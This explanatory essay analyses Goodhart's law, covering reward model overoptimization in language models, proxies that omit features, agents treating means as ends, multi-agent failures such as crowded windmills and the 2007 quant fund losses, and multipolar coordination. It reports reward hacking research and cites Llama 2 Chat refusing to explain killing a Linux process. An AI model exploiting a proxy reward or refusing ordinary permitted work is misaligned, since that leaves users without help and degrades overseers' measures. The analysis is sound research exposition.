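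We can picture a walker who wants to go north but follows a compass that points 60° too far east. In an open field, every 100 meters still takes him 50 meters north. Then he meets a fence that runs roughly southeast, at 120° clockwise from north. He follows it that way because he can't get further in the compass's direction otherwise. Every 100 meters along the fence takes him 50 meters further in the compass's direction but 50 meters back south. The fences stand for limits on what the program can do, such as the rule that no action can have a probability below zero. Some fences do no harm, and a more accurate compass makes harm less likely. But each new fence along the path is closer to perpendicular to the compass direction than the last, so following it is more likely to take him south.

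Wentworth's comment was an objection to this account. One co-author conceded that the paper's definition of closeness weights all situations equally, but that in many practical cases two rewards seem close only in the situations that ordinary behavior produces.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured such a peak in language models. As in the later experiments by Coste and colleagues, a large reward model stood in for human judgment. The proxies were smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. In some experiments they picked the best of up to 60,000 answers, which is about 16 bits of pressure. In others they used reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself step by step.

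They expressed pressure as a distance, *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence is a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it started. The true score, counted from its starting level, followed two curves:

best of *n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. On the first curve, the true score peaks at *d* = α/2β, where it reaches α²/4β. It returns to its starting level at twice that distance and then falls below it. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at a distance of 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. On the second curve, the peak is at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the first curve after seeing data only up to *n*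 = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

The curves are averages over many prompts, and individual prompts follow them less neatly. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers was a sponge. The best of 100 was a tornado, with a much higher proxy score and a much lower true score. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, and its true score, which came from the large reward model, was slightly higher than the sponge's. Most people would probably disagree with that ranking. Gao and colleagues say the main thing their experiment leaves out is the gap between such labels and what people intend.

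They think extremal Goodhart is mainly responsible for the fall in the true score, since normally distributed noise alone would not cause one. For example, if longer answers are always better in a reward model's training data, the model may score longer answers higher without limit, even though extra length eventually stops helping.

The true score peaked at almost the same distance for a language model with 6 billion parameters as for a less capable one with 1.2 billion. The larger model gained less from optimization because its answers were better to begin with. Increasing the size of the reward model did slow the decline in the true score, because β was smaller. The harm depended much more on the quality of the proxy and the distance moved than on the size of the language model. However, Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes of language model, and neither could manipulate the reward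 model on purpose.

Distance is also an imperfect measure of pressure. Reinforcement learning required much more distance than best-of-*n* selection to produce comparable effects. Some changes add distance without affecting either score, while a small, targeted change can alter behavior a lot.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found a similar pattern in methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The second curve fitted these results too, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

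In practice, developers mostly limit how far the model moves. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes how Llama 2 Chat, a 2023 model, refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which is an ordinary way to stop a program. The lecture names a penalty on KL divergence as the main practical remedy for over-optimization. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, such a penalty worked like stopping training early. It kept the language model from moving as far but did not improve the true score at any given distance.

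### How small pushes add up

Many agents can also cover a distance together. Suppose 1,000 agents each shift a shared condition, such as the water level of a lake, by 0.01. If all of them push the same way, the total is 10. If each is equally likely to raise or lower the level, independently of the others, most of the pushes cancel out and the total is typically about 0.3. If the pushes correlate at 0.1, it is typically about 3.2. For *N* agents with pushes of size *s* and correlation *r*, the typical total is:

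*s* × √(*N* [1 + (*N* − 1)*r*])

A correlation of 0.1 is roughly what results when 66% of the agents push one way and 34% the other. The surplus of about 316 agents moves the level by 3.2. If the ordinary range extends from −1 to 1, independent pushes move the level outside it less than 0.2% of the time, while a majority of this size does so almost every time. With a million agents, independent pushes typically move the level by 10, and pushes with a correlation of 0.1 move it by more than 3,000. In a large society, even slight agreement can move conditions much further than any single member could.

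Correlation also limited what a group could gain by pooling its judgments, but adding a judge whose errors resemble the others' never makes the average less accurate. Pushes on a shared condition add up instead of being averaged, so every additional agent who pushes the same way moves the lake further, even without any advantage that grows over time.

Overlapping values can make such agreement more common. Most people want warm homes and easy travel, and where they burn fuel to get them, they all add carbon dioxide to the same atmosphere, even if none of them wants these things very intensely. If people's values lead them to change different things, each condition may stay close to its familiar range, just as the lake moves by only 0.01 when the other 999 agents are changing something else.

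Many small pushes can also make a weak optimizer dangerous. Suppose the lake's level varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1, and a dam fails when the water is 4 above the original average. Ordinary variation reaches that height in about one case in 32,000, so an agent who selects for high water needs about 15 bits of selection pressure. If other people's small pushes have already raised the average by 2, ordinary variation reaches that height in one case in 44, and the agent needs only 5.5 bits.

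If conditions change slowly, people may have time to measure again. Gao and colleagues calculate that collecting fresh human feedback at *k* stages of training, instead of only at the start, would raise the final true score by β*d* log *k*, assuming that the constants stay the same from stage to stage and the distances add up. The farmers could benefit similarly by adding one sack each year. The third sack would add 21 bushels instead of the predicted 27, and they could correct their rule before the harvest starts to shrink. The ferry company gets no such warning, because a crossing with 200 passengers goes as smoothly as one with 100. The people around the lake get no warning either if each of them sees only a change of 0.01 and nobody tracks the total.

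## Many partial values: what is covered and how it is traded off

The farmers' rule and the ferry company's count went wrong only after conditions changed. Other proxies are more obviously flawed because they leave out part of what the goal depends on. Neth calls these subset proxies. A school that pursues reading scores, for example, ignores friendship under all conditions. Few people care about everything, so almost every member of a society pursues a subset proxy of whatever standard we judge the society by. Others may or may not make up for what each member leaves out.

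### What happens to a feature that nobody pursues

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who can change the world only through a powerful robot. The person always wants more of each of several features of the world. Each feature has a minimum value, and raising any feature uses more of a limited supply of resources. The person gives the robot a proxy that includes only some of the features, and the robot changes the world step by step to raise the proxy until it can rise no further.

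They prove that if this process settles down, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible value. Suppose the robot stopped while an omitted feature was still above its minimum. It could then lower that feature a little without lowering the proxy, and use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy does include. The proxy would rise, so the process had not settled. For this to happen, it is enough that the omitted feature takes up resources that have another use.

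Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers value the sum of four features: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users' attention is finite, so the squares of the four features can add up to at most 100. The proxy contains only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose the site starts with 3 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 18. As the software shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, the total first rises to 20, when all four features are at 5. Then it falls to 14.1, with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and nothing for the other two. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that the total eventually dropped below its starting level whichever two features they put into the proxy.

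A feature's lowest value may not be very bad, and their second theorem concerns how large the loss can get. It relies on a condition that Neth calls Compactness. For any given level of value, the states of the world that reach that level and that the resources allow, ignoring the features' lower limits, must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually reach a state that the resources don't allow or that falls below that level. If Compactness holds, pursuing any subset proxy leaves the person below any given level of value, provided that an omitted feature can fall low enough. If it fails, this result does not hold for at least one subset proxy. Diminishing returns are usually enough for Compactness, meaning that each feature contributes separately and its benefit per unit of resources shrinks toward zero as the feature grows.

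### Happiness and beauty

Neth illustrates the model with two features, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. The goal is *x* + *y*, neither feature can fall below 0, and the resource limit is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, so each additional unit of a feature doubles the resources that feature uses. The best possible state has 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. If a society pursues happiness alone, beauty falls to 0 but still uses 2^0 = 1 of the 20 resources. That leaves 19 for happiness, so the total is log2 19, or 4.25.

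The result is far worse if beauty can become negative. With a lower limit of −10 instead of 0, the society gives up ten more units of beauty to raise happiness from 4.25 to only 4.32, and the total drops to −5.7. It makes this trade because the proxy does not include beauty.

Neth has two objections to Compactness. The first is that it does not establish that anybody ends up worse off than before. The example satisfies the condition, but a society that starts with 2 of each feature, a total of 4, gains slightly by pursuing happiness alone, because beauty cannot fall below 0. The second is that Compactness excludes every goal with a limit to how bad things can get. If we compress the total onto a scale from 0 to 1 without changing how the states rank, the condition fails, but the society still ends up in the same lopsided state when it pursues happiness alone.

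Neth therefore proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if at least one omitted feature is above its minimum in every best possible state. Fully optimizing the proxy then misses the best outcome. Actual Balance, a stronger condition, holds if some omitted feature is currently above its minimum and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the current one. Fully optimizing the proxy is then worse than doing nothing. In the example, Minimal Balance always holds, since the best state has 3.32 units of beauty. Actual Balance depends on the starting point. It holds for a society with 3 units of each feature, whose total of 6 exceeds anything it could achieve without beauty, but not for one with 2 units of each.

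These conditions also assume less about value than Compactness does. Actual Balance requires only an order of better and worse states, and Minimal Balance requires only that some state is best. Neth defends Minimal Balance by comparing the features to parties who bargain over fixed resources. In this comparison, a proxy that covers only some of the features is like a settlement that only some of the parties reach, and a good settlement would hardly leave all the absent parties with nothing.

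The conditions seem plausible for most things people care about, but they concern only where the process ends. Neth acknowledges that one can't tell from the model how soon the harm begins without further assumptions about the path.

### How much concern is enough

Complete neglect is an extreme assumption. Suppose instead that happiness has weight *w* and beauty has weight 1 − *w*, so the society maximizes *wx* + (1 − *w*)*y*. The best plan then divides the resources in proportion to the weights, with 2^*x* = 20*w* and 2^*y* = 20(1 − *w*), as long as neither feature reaches its lower limit.

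| Weight on happiness | Happiness | Beauty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 70% | 3.81 | 2.58 | 6.39 |
| 80% | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 90% | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 95% or more | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

A weight of 30% on beauty recovers about 90% of the value that the society loses by pursuing happiness alone, and even 10% recovers more than a third. A modest weight recovers this much because the first units of a neglected feature take few resources. But a weight of 5% or less recovers nothing. When beauty is at 0, a small increase in it takes one nineteenth of the resources that the same increase in happiness takes, so it is worthwhile only if beauty has more than one nineteenth of the weight of happiness.

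The weights could describe one ruler's mixed feelings or a population in which some people care about happiness and others about beauty. In a population, though, the weights also depend on who has power.

A society that cannot weigh beauty directly could leave it alone. If it starts with 2 of each feature and raises happiness to 4 while leaving beauty at 2, it reaches a total of 6. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can do better by changing the proxy repeatedly. At each stage, the robot trades off only the features that matter most and least at the margin and keeps the others fixed. Under Compactness and some further assumptions about the shape of the goal and the resource limit, this leads to the best possible state.

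Neth objects that such a procedure requires measuring every feature, and people resort to proxies because they can't do that. Pursuing several proxies at once is more practical but still misses whatever none of them measures. Neth's most modest suggestion is to stop when things get worse and look for a better proxy. This requires only a general sense of whether life is improving, though even that may be hard to get because effects can be delayed. A decline may also have nothing to do with the proxy. All these remedies work better if somebody already cares about the omitted feature and complains when it declines.

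### What more agents add

Suppose 20 features matter and each agent cares about 5 of them, picked at random. Each agent omits any particular feature with probability 0.75, so *N* agents leave 20 × 0.75^*N* features uncovered on average. That is 15 features for one agent, about 1.1 for ten and 0.004 for thirty. Only about one in 280 groups of thirty agents leaves any feature uncovered.

We can extend Neth's example to estimate the value of this coverage. The goal is now the sum of all 20 features, none of which can fall below 0. A feature at level *x* uses 2^*x* units of resources, and the features together can use at most 200. The best total is 66, again with 3.32 of each. Suppose each agent weighs its 5 features equally, and the group maximizes the sum of everybody's values. A group of any size then optimizes as much as the resources permit.

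However, the agents' concerns may not be independent. In the right half of the table, 4 of the 20 features matter to none of the agents, and each agent picks 5 of the other 16.

| Agents | Uncovered (independent) | Total (independent) | Uncovered (4 shared omissions) | Total (4 shared omissions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 61 | 4.4 | 54 |
| 30 | 0.004 | 65 | 4.0 | 57 |
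| No limit | 0 | 66 | 4 | 58 |

Ten independent agents, each ignoring three quarters of what matters, together achieve more than 90% of the best total, while a single agent achieves 39%. The ten optimize no less than the single agent, so the benefit of having more agents here comes entirely from covering more features. If all the agents omit the same 4 features, adding more agents still helps with the other 16 but never with those 4.

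A large society will probably contain a few enthusiasts for almost anything. Suppose 10 people out of 1,000 care about a feature that the other 990 ignore. The feature is covered, but it has only 0.2% of the total weight. In this model, when the whole society decides jointly, any feature with less than 0.5% stays at 0, just as it would if nobody cared about it. The ten may do better if they have resources of their own to spend.

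The totals in the table also depend on adding the features, so having four features at their minimum puts the society only about an eighth below the best total. If the goal is instead the product of the features, a single feature at 0 makes the total 0, and a group whose members all omit the same feature achieves nothing, however large it is. Yudkowsky's mind without boredom, which replays its best experience forever, is meant to be an example. People who disagree about how fragile value is may therefore agree on which features a civilization lacks but disagree on whether the others are worth much without them.

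### Why one species may share its omissions

How independent an agent's concerns are depends on where they come from. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky asks why humans care about so many things when natural selection has a single criterion, the number of copies that genes leave behind. Unlike people, a creature that wanted only to spread its genes would eat because food is necessary for reproduction and would never use contraception.

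Yudkowsky's explanation starts with animals that could not plan, and so could not foresee that a youngster who eats fat now will survive the winter and have offspring later. But evolution could produce brains that found the taste of fat rewarding in itself. It also rewarded building nests, helping siblings, forming alliances and much else that had tended to go along with reproduction. When some brains later became able to plan ahead, they planned how to get these existing rewards, which left them with what Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire". Replacing the whole system with one explicit goal would have been a much larger change, and evolution proceeds by small changes.

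Each of these desires is itself a proxy for reproduction, and people now pursue many of them in ways that do nothing for it. This is fortunate from a human point of view. Selection by one criterion produced agents who each care about many features, so even a single evolved agent values far more things than a paperclip maximizer does. Little in the explanation is specific to humans, so there is some reason to expect that intelligent creatures elsewhere would also have many partial drives, though less reason to expect the same ones. The essay is an informal argument, and Yudkowsky allows that a species that kept evolving for long enough, perhaps a billion years, might turn into creatures devoted to outreproducing one another, as the aliens in *The Mote in God's Eye* gradually do.

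The same history suggests that members of a species share many omissions. Useful genes spread until nearly every member has them, so people inherit roughly the same basic drives and lack the same others. A billion humans are therefore very different from a billion random draws from all the values a mind could have. Culture and personal experience add variety, but probably more to how people weigh and combine their drives than to the drives themselves. Foxes evolve to catch rabbits while rabbits evolve to escape foxes, and Yudkowsky remarks that "there are as many evolutions as species". Species with separate histories should have more independent omissions, except where similar conditions have given them similar drives, such as a liking for food or an attachment to their young.

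If no member of a society cares about a feature, even on reflection, its absence does no harm by the members' own standards. The absence of the four features in the right half of the table is therefore a loss only to someone outside the group.

### When every feature counts

Complete coverage is not enough for a good outcome. Cross and colleagues study tradeoff proxies, which rise with every feature the goal depends on but weigh the features differently than the goal does. Unlimited pursuit of a tradeoff proxy always leads to the Pareto frontier, the set of states from which nobody can increase one feature without reducing another. Any loss in one feature therefore comes with a gain in another, but the frontier can still contain very bad states.

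Their Theorem 6.1 applies whenever the set of possible states is bounded. For any level of human value, some tradeoff proxy drives human value to that level or below, in the limit of unlimited optimization, if and only if the frontier contains a state that people value at that level or lower. The proof takes an arbitrary point on the frontier and constructs a tradeoff proxy whose unique optimum is that point. This works because no possible state is at least as good as that point in every feature and better in one, so a surface of states that the proxy ranks equally can be bent to touch the set of possible states only there.

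Cross and colleagues give the example of an AI system that buys ingredients for a restaurant and prepares the meals. Its objective includes the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate figures for both. Better ingredients mean fewer meals. Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 10, their squares can add up to at most 100, and the owner values their sum. The best total is 14.1, with about 7.1 of each. Now let the proxy be the number of meals plus one fortieth of satisfaction squared. It rises with both features, but within the limit it is highest at 10 for meals and 0 for satisfaction, where the owner's total is only 10. A subset proxy that counted only meals would give the same result. However, no state on this frontier has a total below 10, so unlimited pursuit of a tradeoff proxy cannot do worse than that.

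The shape of the set of possible states often matters more than the disagreement itself. Suppose people value feature *a* twice as much as feature *b*, so their goal is 2*a* + *b*, while a society pursues *a* + 2*b*.

| What is possible | Where the society ends up | Value to people | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* each up to 10 | *a* = 10, *b* = 10 | 30 | 30 |
| *a*² + *b*² at most 100 | *a* = 4.5, *b* = 8.9 | 17.9 | 22.4 |
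| *a* + *b* at most 10 | *a* = 0, *b* = 10 | 10 | 20 |

When the features don't compete, the disagreement has no effect. With a curved limit, each feature becomes harder to increase the more of it there already is, so even a lopsided society keeps some of both. With a straight limit, it abandons *a* completely. If the society also had to use its whole budget, so that *a* + *b* were always exactly 10, abandoning *a* would produce the worst possible state. Cross and colleagues prove that a tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst possible state only if some state is neither better nor worse than another, where "better" means higher in at least one feature and lower in none. They consider limits that meet this condition possible but not very natural, and say the same of limits that rule out any harm.

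These weights differ by a factor of two in each direction. Small differences do much less damage, for the same reason that a guidebook with small errors never leads to a terrible hotel. Suppose the limit is *a* + *b* ≤ 10, the judge weights *a* at 49% and *b* at 51%, and the society reverses those weights. The society ends up with 10 of *a* and none of *b*, the feature that the judge slightly prefers. The judge values this outcome at 4.9, which is 96% of the 5.1 that the best possible state is worth to him. So outcomes can be almost equally good even when they look completely different. The judge would lose much more if he valued variety in itself, but then his disagreement with the society would no longer be small.

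An error that looks small may also be large compared with the average reward an agent can achieve. The 2025 paper *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes an agent that can reach a goal worth *M* only through an intermediate state worth −1. After reaching the goal, the agent spends a very long time in an ordinary state worth 0. The proxy values the intermediate state at *M*/20. If *M* is 100 and the wait lasts 1,000 steps, an agent that keeps reaching the goal averages roughly 0.1 per step. An agent that stays in the intermediate state gets 5 per step on the proxy but −1 in reality. The error is small compared with 100 but large compared with 0.1, so an agent that maximizes the proxy never leaves the intermediate state. People who save for a purpose and come to enjoy saving for its own sake may behave a little like this.

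### A feature that only the outsider values

Suppose an outsider values 20 features equally, and a distant civilization pursues 19 of them and ignores the last. Even if the two sides agree on everything else, the civilization's best state can be worth very different amounts to the outsider, depending on how the features combine and how low the omitted one can fall. If the features are added and the omitted one cannot fall below 0, that state is worth 64.4 out of a possible 66.4. If they are multiplied, it is worth 0. If they are added but the omitted feature can fall to −100, it is worth about −35. The number of inhabitants doesn't affect these results, because none of them cares about the omitted feature.

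Some features have a harmless minimum. If only the outsider cares about music, the worst the civilization can do is produce none. But a civilization can keep adding to the suffering of farm animals. Decent treatment takes land and food that the inhabitants would rather use for something else, so if they are indifferent to the animals, the theorem about omitted features applies fully. Knowing how bad the absence of a feature can get, and whether the inhabitants have another use for the resources it requires, would tell an outsider much more than knowing only that the civilization ignores one feature in twenty.

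The theorem does not apply if raising the feature takes no resources, or if the feature is a by-product. People who plant a forest for timber also get birdsong, whether they care about it or not. And if the feature is already at its minimum, further optimization cannot reduce it. Actual Balance then fails for this feature, and everything the civilization does to increase the other 19 also benefits the outsider.

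Several civilizations with separate evolutionary histories might each value some things the others ignore. If each of ten civilizations had an independent 50% chance of ignoring a feature, all ten would ignore it only about once in 1,000 cases. But this helps only where they influence the same outcomes. A civilization that treats its own animals well does nothing for the animals of a civilization it never meets.

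## Acting on a measure: effects that appear only when many act

A nurse on a hospital ward uses patients' temperatures to judge who is fit to go home. Infection weakens patients and also gives them a fever, so patients with normal readings are fitter on average. If the nurse sends home those with the lowest readings, he is selecting, and the dangers are the noise and unfamiliar conditions described earlier. If he acts to lower the readings, he is intervening, and causal Goodhart becomes possible.

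The distinction matters when somebody is wrong about causes. A nurse who believes that fever makes patients weak can still use temperature to identify weak patients, because the two are correlated whatever the cause. His mistake does harm once he treats the fever instead of the infection. Garrabrant gives the example, which Manheim repeats in the 2018 blog post *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, of a person who notices that height correlates with skill at basketball and takes up basketball to grow taller.

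Manheim and Garrabrant describe three forms of causal Goodhart, and all three can occur on the ward.

In the first case, somebody intervenes on a shared cause of the measure and the goal. For example, a doctor gives every patient an antibiotic, so fitness improves and temperatures fall. But temperature now predicts fitness less well, because the remaining differences in fitness come from things like age and poor sleep. If infection accounts for three quarters of the variance in both fitness and temperature, and the other influences are independent, low temperature and fitness correlate at 0.75. A treatment that halves the differences in severity reduces the correlation to 0.43. One that cures everybody reduces it to zero, so a nurse who still chooses patients by temperature is choosing at random, even though the patients are better off.

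In the second form, someone intervenes on an intermediary, a link in the chain between goal and measure. A fever-reducing tablet, for example, lowers the temperature reading without treating the infection. In the third form, someone manipulates the measure directly, for instance by writing 37°C on the chart without looking at the thermometer.

None of this takes much optimization pressure. Choosing whether to give a tablet applies at most 1 bit, yet the tablet can cut the link completely for the patient who takes it. This can happen even if the nurse understands the situation correctly. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that causal Goodhart requires neither uncertainty nor a wrong idea of how the variables relate, since the action produces the effect.

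The measure becomes less reliable across the ward as more patients intervene. Suppose 40 of 100 patients have an infection with a fever. If 4 of the 40 take a tablet that lowers their temperature to normal, 4 of the 64 normal readings are misleading, or about 6%. If all 40 take one, every reading is normal and 40% are misleading, so the nurse can no longer use temperature to tell who is infected. The patients may only want to feel better, and none of them needs to care about the chart.

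### A hundred windmills on one ridge

In Manheim and Garrabrant's windmill example, a single regulator makes the wind forecast inaccurate by building too many windmills in one place, but separate owners can together have the same effect.

In this example, each windmill on a ridge slows the wind at all the others by 0.5% of the wind's original speed. A windmill's power rises with the cube of the wind speed, and an owner needs half the forecast output to cover costs. In the table, 1 unit is the forecast output of one windmill.

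| Windmills | Output of each, compared with forecast | Total output | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 74% | 14.8 | 4.8 |
| 42 | 50% | 21.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 13% | 12.9 | −37.1 |

A hundred owners look at the same wind map in the same year, and each correctly concludes that one windmill would earn twice what it costs. If they all build, they lose most of their money and together produce less power than 20 windmills would have. The map is accurate for an owner who builds alone, but each owner's causal model fails when all of them build, because it treats what the others do as fixed. As with the lake, each contribution is too small to attract attention, since one more windmill at first reduces each neighbor's output by only about 1.5%.

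A single company that owned the whole ridge would be more likely to avoid this, because it would bear all the losses and so have a reason to study how its windmills affect one another. But if it skipped that study and checked each site separately against the old map, it would build the same hundred windmills.

### Accidental steering and failed coordination

Manheim's *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2019) sorts failures among several optimizing agents into five categories. Manheim gave a first version of the list in a 2018 blog post, but doubted whether the categories were complete or free of overlap.

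Accidental steering occurs when several agents change a system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate, causing a failure already known from single agents. In Manheim's first toy model, a measure tracks the goal until a condition passes a threshold, after which raising the measure does harm. No agent can move the condition past the threshold alone, but their combined contributions do. Closely related goals can make this worse, even when they are compatible, because the agents then try to change the same things.

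Two agents are enough if they react to each other. Manheim mentions two simple pricing programs on Amazon that together raised the price of an unremarkable biology book to tens of millions of dollars. To use invented numbers, if one seller always charges 99% of the other's price, and the other always charges 125% of the first one's, each round multiplies both prices by about 1.24. A $100 book then passes $20 million in the 58th round. Either rule would be harmless against a competitor whose price did not change.

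Coordination failure occurs when agents clash even though their goals could be compatible. In Manheim's model, each agent gets a share of a fixed resource in proportion to what it spends on acquiring it, and whatever it spends this way is no longer available for using that share. Research grants work a little like this. If ten laboratories each spend 10 hours on applications, each gets a tenth of the money. If each spends 40 hours instead, the shares stay the same, but together the laboratories have 300 fewer hours for research.

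In the other three categories, an opponent exploits gaps in a victim's model, feeds the victim false or selected evidence, or tampers with the victim's goal or the system it runs on.

Accidental steering does not seem to be a new mechanism. Manheim writes that it "differs only in that agents do not anticipate the actions of other agents". The hundred owners jointly produce a causal failure, and the agents in the threshold model produce an extremal one. The new difficulty is that nobody can find the problem by examining any single agent, since each one's behavior would be harmless without the others.

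Coordination failure is harder to classify. Manheim attributes all five categories to models that do not fully account for other agents, but coordination can fail without such a mistake. Suppose the owners build one after another and measure the wind afresh each time. They stop at 42 windmills, because a 43rd would lose money. Every owner has predicted the wind correctly, but their combined profit is almost nothing. With 20 windmills, they would have earned 4.8 units. No owner's measure has diverged from that owner's goal. If the goal is joint profit, however, "this windmill pays for itself" is a proxy that fails after the first 20 windmills, because each of the next 22 passes the test but lowers the total. So even this case resembles extremal Goodhart by the group's standard. Rivalry that rewards harmful behavior can add to the damage, but the loss on the ridge occurs without it.

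### The quantitative funds in August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that choose shares by computer model suffered losses that were unprecedented for them. These funds buy shares that their models rank highly and sell borrowed shares that the models rank poorly, in roughly equal amounts, so that general market movements should cancel out. The main US share index rose on 7 and 8 August while the funds were losing heavily. The press reported that some of the most consistently profitable funds lost between 5% and 30% that month.

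Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records, so in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2007) they simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells those that did better. In 2006 its daily returns had a standard deviation of 0.52%. On 7, 8 and 9 August 2007 it lost 1.16%, 2.83% and 2.86%, and on 10 August it gained 5.92%. A fund that borrowed to hold positions worth eight times its capital would have lost just over a quarter of that capital in three days.

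Khandani and Lo suggest that somebody sold off one or more large portfolios quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. The sale lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned and raised the prices of shares they had sold short. Those funds lost money and cut their own positions, which moved prices further in the same direction. The rebound fits this explanation, since bad news about the companies would presumably have had a more lasting effect on prices. A fund with the same borrowing that kept its positions all week would have lost only about 2% to 6%, depending on how it rebalanced. Many funds made their losses permanent by cutting their positions as a precaution.

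Past price movements were a reasonable guide to risk for a fund that sold alone, but a poor one when many holders of the same shares sold together. Khandani and Lo illustrate this with an imaginary strategy that buys shares with odd identification numbers and sells those with even ones. If enough funds adopted it and a large one closed its positions quickly, all of them would lose money, even though the strategy is not based on any belief about the shares that could be wrong.

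The simulated strategy's average daily return before costs had also fallen gradually, from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, which Khandani and Lo attribute partly to growing competition. To match the returns of 1998, a fund would have had to increase its positions from twice its capital to about nine times, making it far more sensitive to other funds' sales.

Stein (2009), in *Presidential Address*, separates two problems that match Manheim's first two categories. The first is accidental steering, which can happen because a trader cannot know how many others are entering the same trade. The second is coordination failure. A trader who borrows the amount that suits him best can raise the risk of a crash for everyone, and this would be true even if he knew exactly who else was in the trade.

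Crowding does not always create a risk of extreme losses. In the model of a trend-following strategy in *Crowding and Tail Risk in Momentum Returns* (Barroso, Edelen and Karehnke, 2020), it does so only when traders ignore how they respond to one another's demand. In the paper's data on institutional holdings, expected crash risk was generally lower where crowding was greater. But managers often still build their portfolios on correlated signals, according to *Trading in Crowded Markets* (2025), so the conditions for another such episode may still exist.

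### Was any fund dominant?

In mid-2007, a commercial database listed over 600 active long/short equity funds and just over 100 in the narrower market-neutral category. Khandani and Lo put the average fund's assets at $229 million and the total at over $160 billion, so an average fund held less than 0.2% of the money. This supports the claim that the losses spread through many funds, none of which controlled the rest.

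It is much weaker evidence about how the losses began. An average does not show the size of the largest funds, and many of the prominent managers in the news that August were not in the database. Khandani and Lo's explanation starts with "one or more sizable" portfolios, so a single large seller may have started the losses. In a second paper, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades and found signs of selling from July onward, with two bursts on the mornings of 1 and 6 August. They also describe a scenario in which several managers separately decided to borrow less, without realizing how many others held the same shares. They call their conclusions indirect and tentative, and the data do not show which account is right. Even if a single seller started the losses, how far they spread depended on how many others held similar positions and how much they had borrowed.

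### When dispersion keeps errors local

If the hundred owners build on separate ridges, no windmill slows another's wind, and accurate forecasts stay accurate. Dispersion then has an advantage. Suppose each owner commissions an independent wind survey with a 5% chance of being badly wrong. On average 5 windmills fail, and the chance that more than 15 fail is below 1 in 10,000. A single company that relies on one survey method with the same 5% chance of being badly wrong also loses 5 windmills on average, but it has a 5% chance of losing all hundred. The separate owners can also compare results and copy whoever did well, which the company can't do with only one method.

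Agents may even spread out without coordinating. Manheim expects that they will often find it easier and more rewarding to work on factors that others are not already changing.

A case of this kind occurred in finance in August 1998, when Russia defaulted on government bonds. Funds that traded bonds, including Long-Term Capital Management, lost enormous sums in the same spiral of forced sales. Yet the share-trading strategy that did so badly in 2007 was almost unaffected that month. Khandani and Lo suggest that fewer firms then traded both bonds and shares, that less money followed such share strategies, and that the funds using them had borrowed less.

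Agents who act on different variables can still cause this problem if their effects combine. In another of Manheim's models, each agent controls a variable that the others cannot see, but everyone suffers once the sum of the variables passes a common threshold. Manheim's example is fishing in several regions, where each group sees only its local fish and the whole population collapses if the combined catch is too large. The hundred ridges would have the same problem if they all fed one power line that could carry the output of only 80 windmills.

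Such connections can also form later. Khandani and Lo measured the correlation between the returns of funds that combine many strategies and those of funds that invest in emerging markets. It rose from 7% between 1994 and 2000 to 52% between 2001 and mid-2007. They read this and similar increases as signs that parts of the industry had become more connected, so that trouble with mortgages could spread to funds that owned none.

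## Bargaining and dividing resources: when many agents act like one

The hundred windmill owners lost money because each decided alone. If they could sign a binding contract, they would build 20 windmills, the most profitable number, and share the profit. They would then act exactly like a single company that owned the whole ridge and understood how its windmills affect one another. Such agreements can prevent much of the harm that members of a society accidentally do to one another. But if capable agents always reach such agreements, a society of them may amount to one powerful optimizer, and an outsider would gain little from its having many members.

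Carlsmith uses "multipolar-unipolar equivalence" for the claim that many agents who jointly optimize the future produce the same kind of result, by an evaluator's standards, as one agent whose values differ slightly from the evaluator's. If the claim is true, the multipolar version of value fragility follows from the single-agent version.

The usual argument that many agents can act like one starts from gains from trade. If a change of plan would benefit at least one agent and harm none, agents who can make binding promises have a reason to adopt it. Once they have made every such change, their joint plan looks like the choice of one agent who maximizes a combination of all their values. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's opinion that "any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent", but points out that the claim needs separate evidence if it is meant as a prediction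 about real agents.

### The mathematics of a combined agent

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about the form such a combination must take. Suppose each member of a group ranks gambles by their expected utility, and the group as a whole does so too. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. Apart from an added constant, the group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions:

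*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ

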